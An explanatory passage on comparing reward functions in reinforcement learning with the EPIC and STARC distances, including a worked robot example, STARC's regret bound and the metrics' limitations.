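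Comparing rewards number by number is misleading, because potential-based shaping can change every number without changing the best policy. EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes such differences first. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, set out the calculation:

1. Choose a probability distribution over states and another over actions. Draw states S and S′ independently from the first and an action A from the second.
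2. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′) by R(s, a, s′) + expected value of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. Any potential-based term cancels.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and calculate the correlation ρ between the two sets of adjusted numbers.
4. The distance is √[(1 − ρ)/2].

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so doubling a reward leaves the distance unchanged. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

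Suppose a robot can be either far from a target or near it, and the task reward is 1 for each step that ends near. One alternative reward adds a shaping term based on a potential of 10 for being near, with γ = 0.9. Another gives reward only for moving from far to near, so a robot can keep collecting reward by stepping away and back. In the calculation, the four possible moves (staying or switching from each state) are equally likely.

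| Move | Task | Task plus potential | Arrivals only | Adjusted, first two | Adjusted, arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far to far | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.275 |
| Far to near | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.275 |
| Near to far | 0 | −10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.225 |
| Near to near | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.225 |

For example, the shaped reward for moving from far to near is 10. Its average is 5 for moves that start far, −5 for moves that start near and 0 overall, so the adjusted value is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5. The task reward and its shaped version have the same adjusted values, so the distance between them is 0. Without the adjustment, the distance would be 0.38. The reward for arrivals has a correlation of only 0.10 with the task reward, which gives a distance of 0.67.

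EPIC compares rewards even on moves that can never happen. If the robot could not stay near the target for two steps in a row, the task reward and the reward for arrivals would be equal on every possible move, but the EPIC distance between them would still be 0.67.

STARC (standardised reward comparison) avoids this by taking account of how the environment works. In one version, the first step replaces each reward by

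expected value of [R + γV(s′)] − V(s)

where V is the value function of some fixed policy under that reward. The result measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. This removes potential-based terms, and also any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves its average unchanged. The next step divides the adjusted rewards by their overall size, and the last measures the distance between them. It is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

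Skalse and colleagues also prove that a small STARC distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. If the second reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) × distance

where J₁ is the expected return under the first reward and U is a constant for the environment. EPIC has no such guarantee. Its bound depends on the size of the reward numbers, which can be large even if all policies have similar returns. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with the actual loss was 0.856 for STARC and 0.778 for EPIC.

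The theorem doesn't give a value for U, so you can't convert a distance of 0.1 directly into a loss. Estimates from samples can also be far off. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.9 between a reward and its potential-shaped version, although the true distance is 0. Their estimates still put the five rewards they compared in the expected order.

The distance also doesn't show directly whether the best policy has changed. With a bonus of 1 for each move right, the cart's best policy is still to dock, but the distance is above 0 because the bonus changes how the wandering policies rank. When the bonus grows past 2.41, the best policy switches from docking to shuttling, yet the distance changes only gradually.

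Both methods can also miss problems involving terminal states. They treat a constant added to every step as a harmless potential, so they give a distance of 0 if the calculation keeps adding the constant after the run has ended. In training, however, adding 2 per move made the cart wander forever.

A small distance is also a poor predictor of how well an agent will learn. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the EPIC distance between a generated reward and the benchmark's own reward barely correlated with the trained agent's score (−0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another). The calculation used only situations that a competent policy visits, so it could have missed a loop that such a policy never enters.
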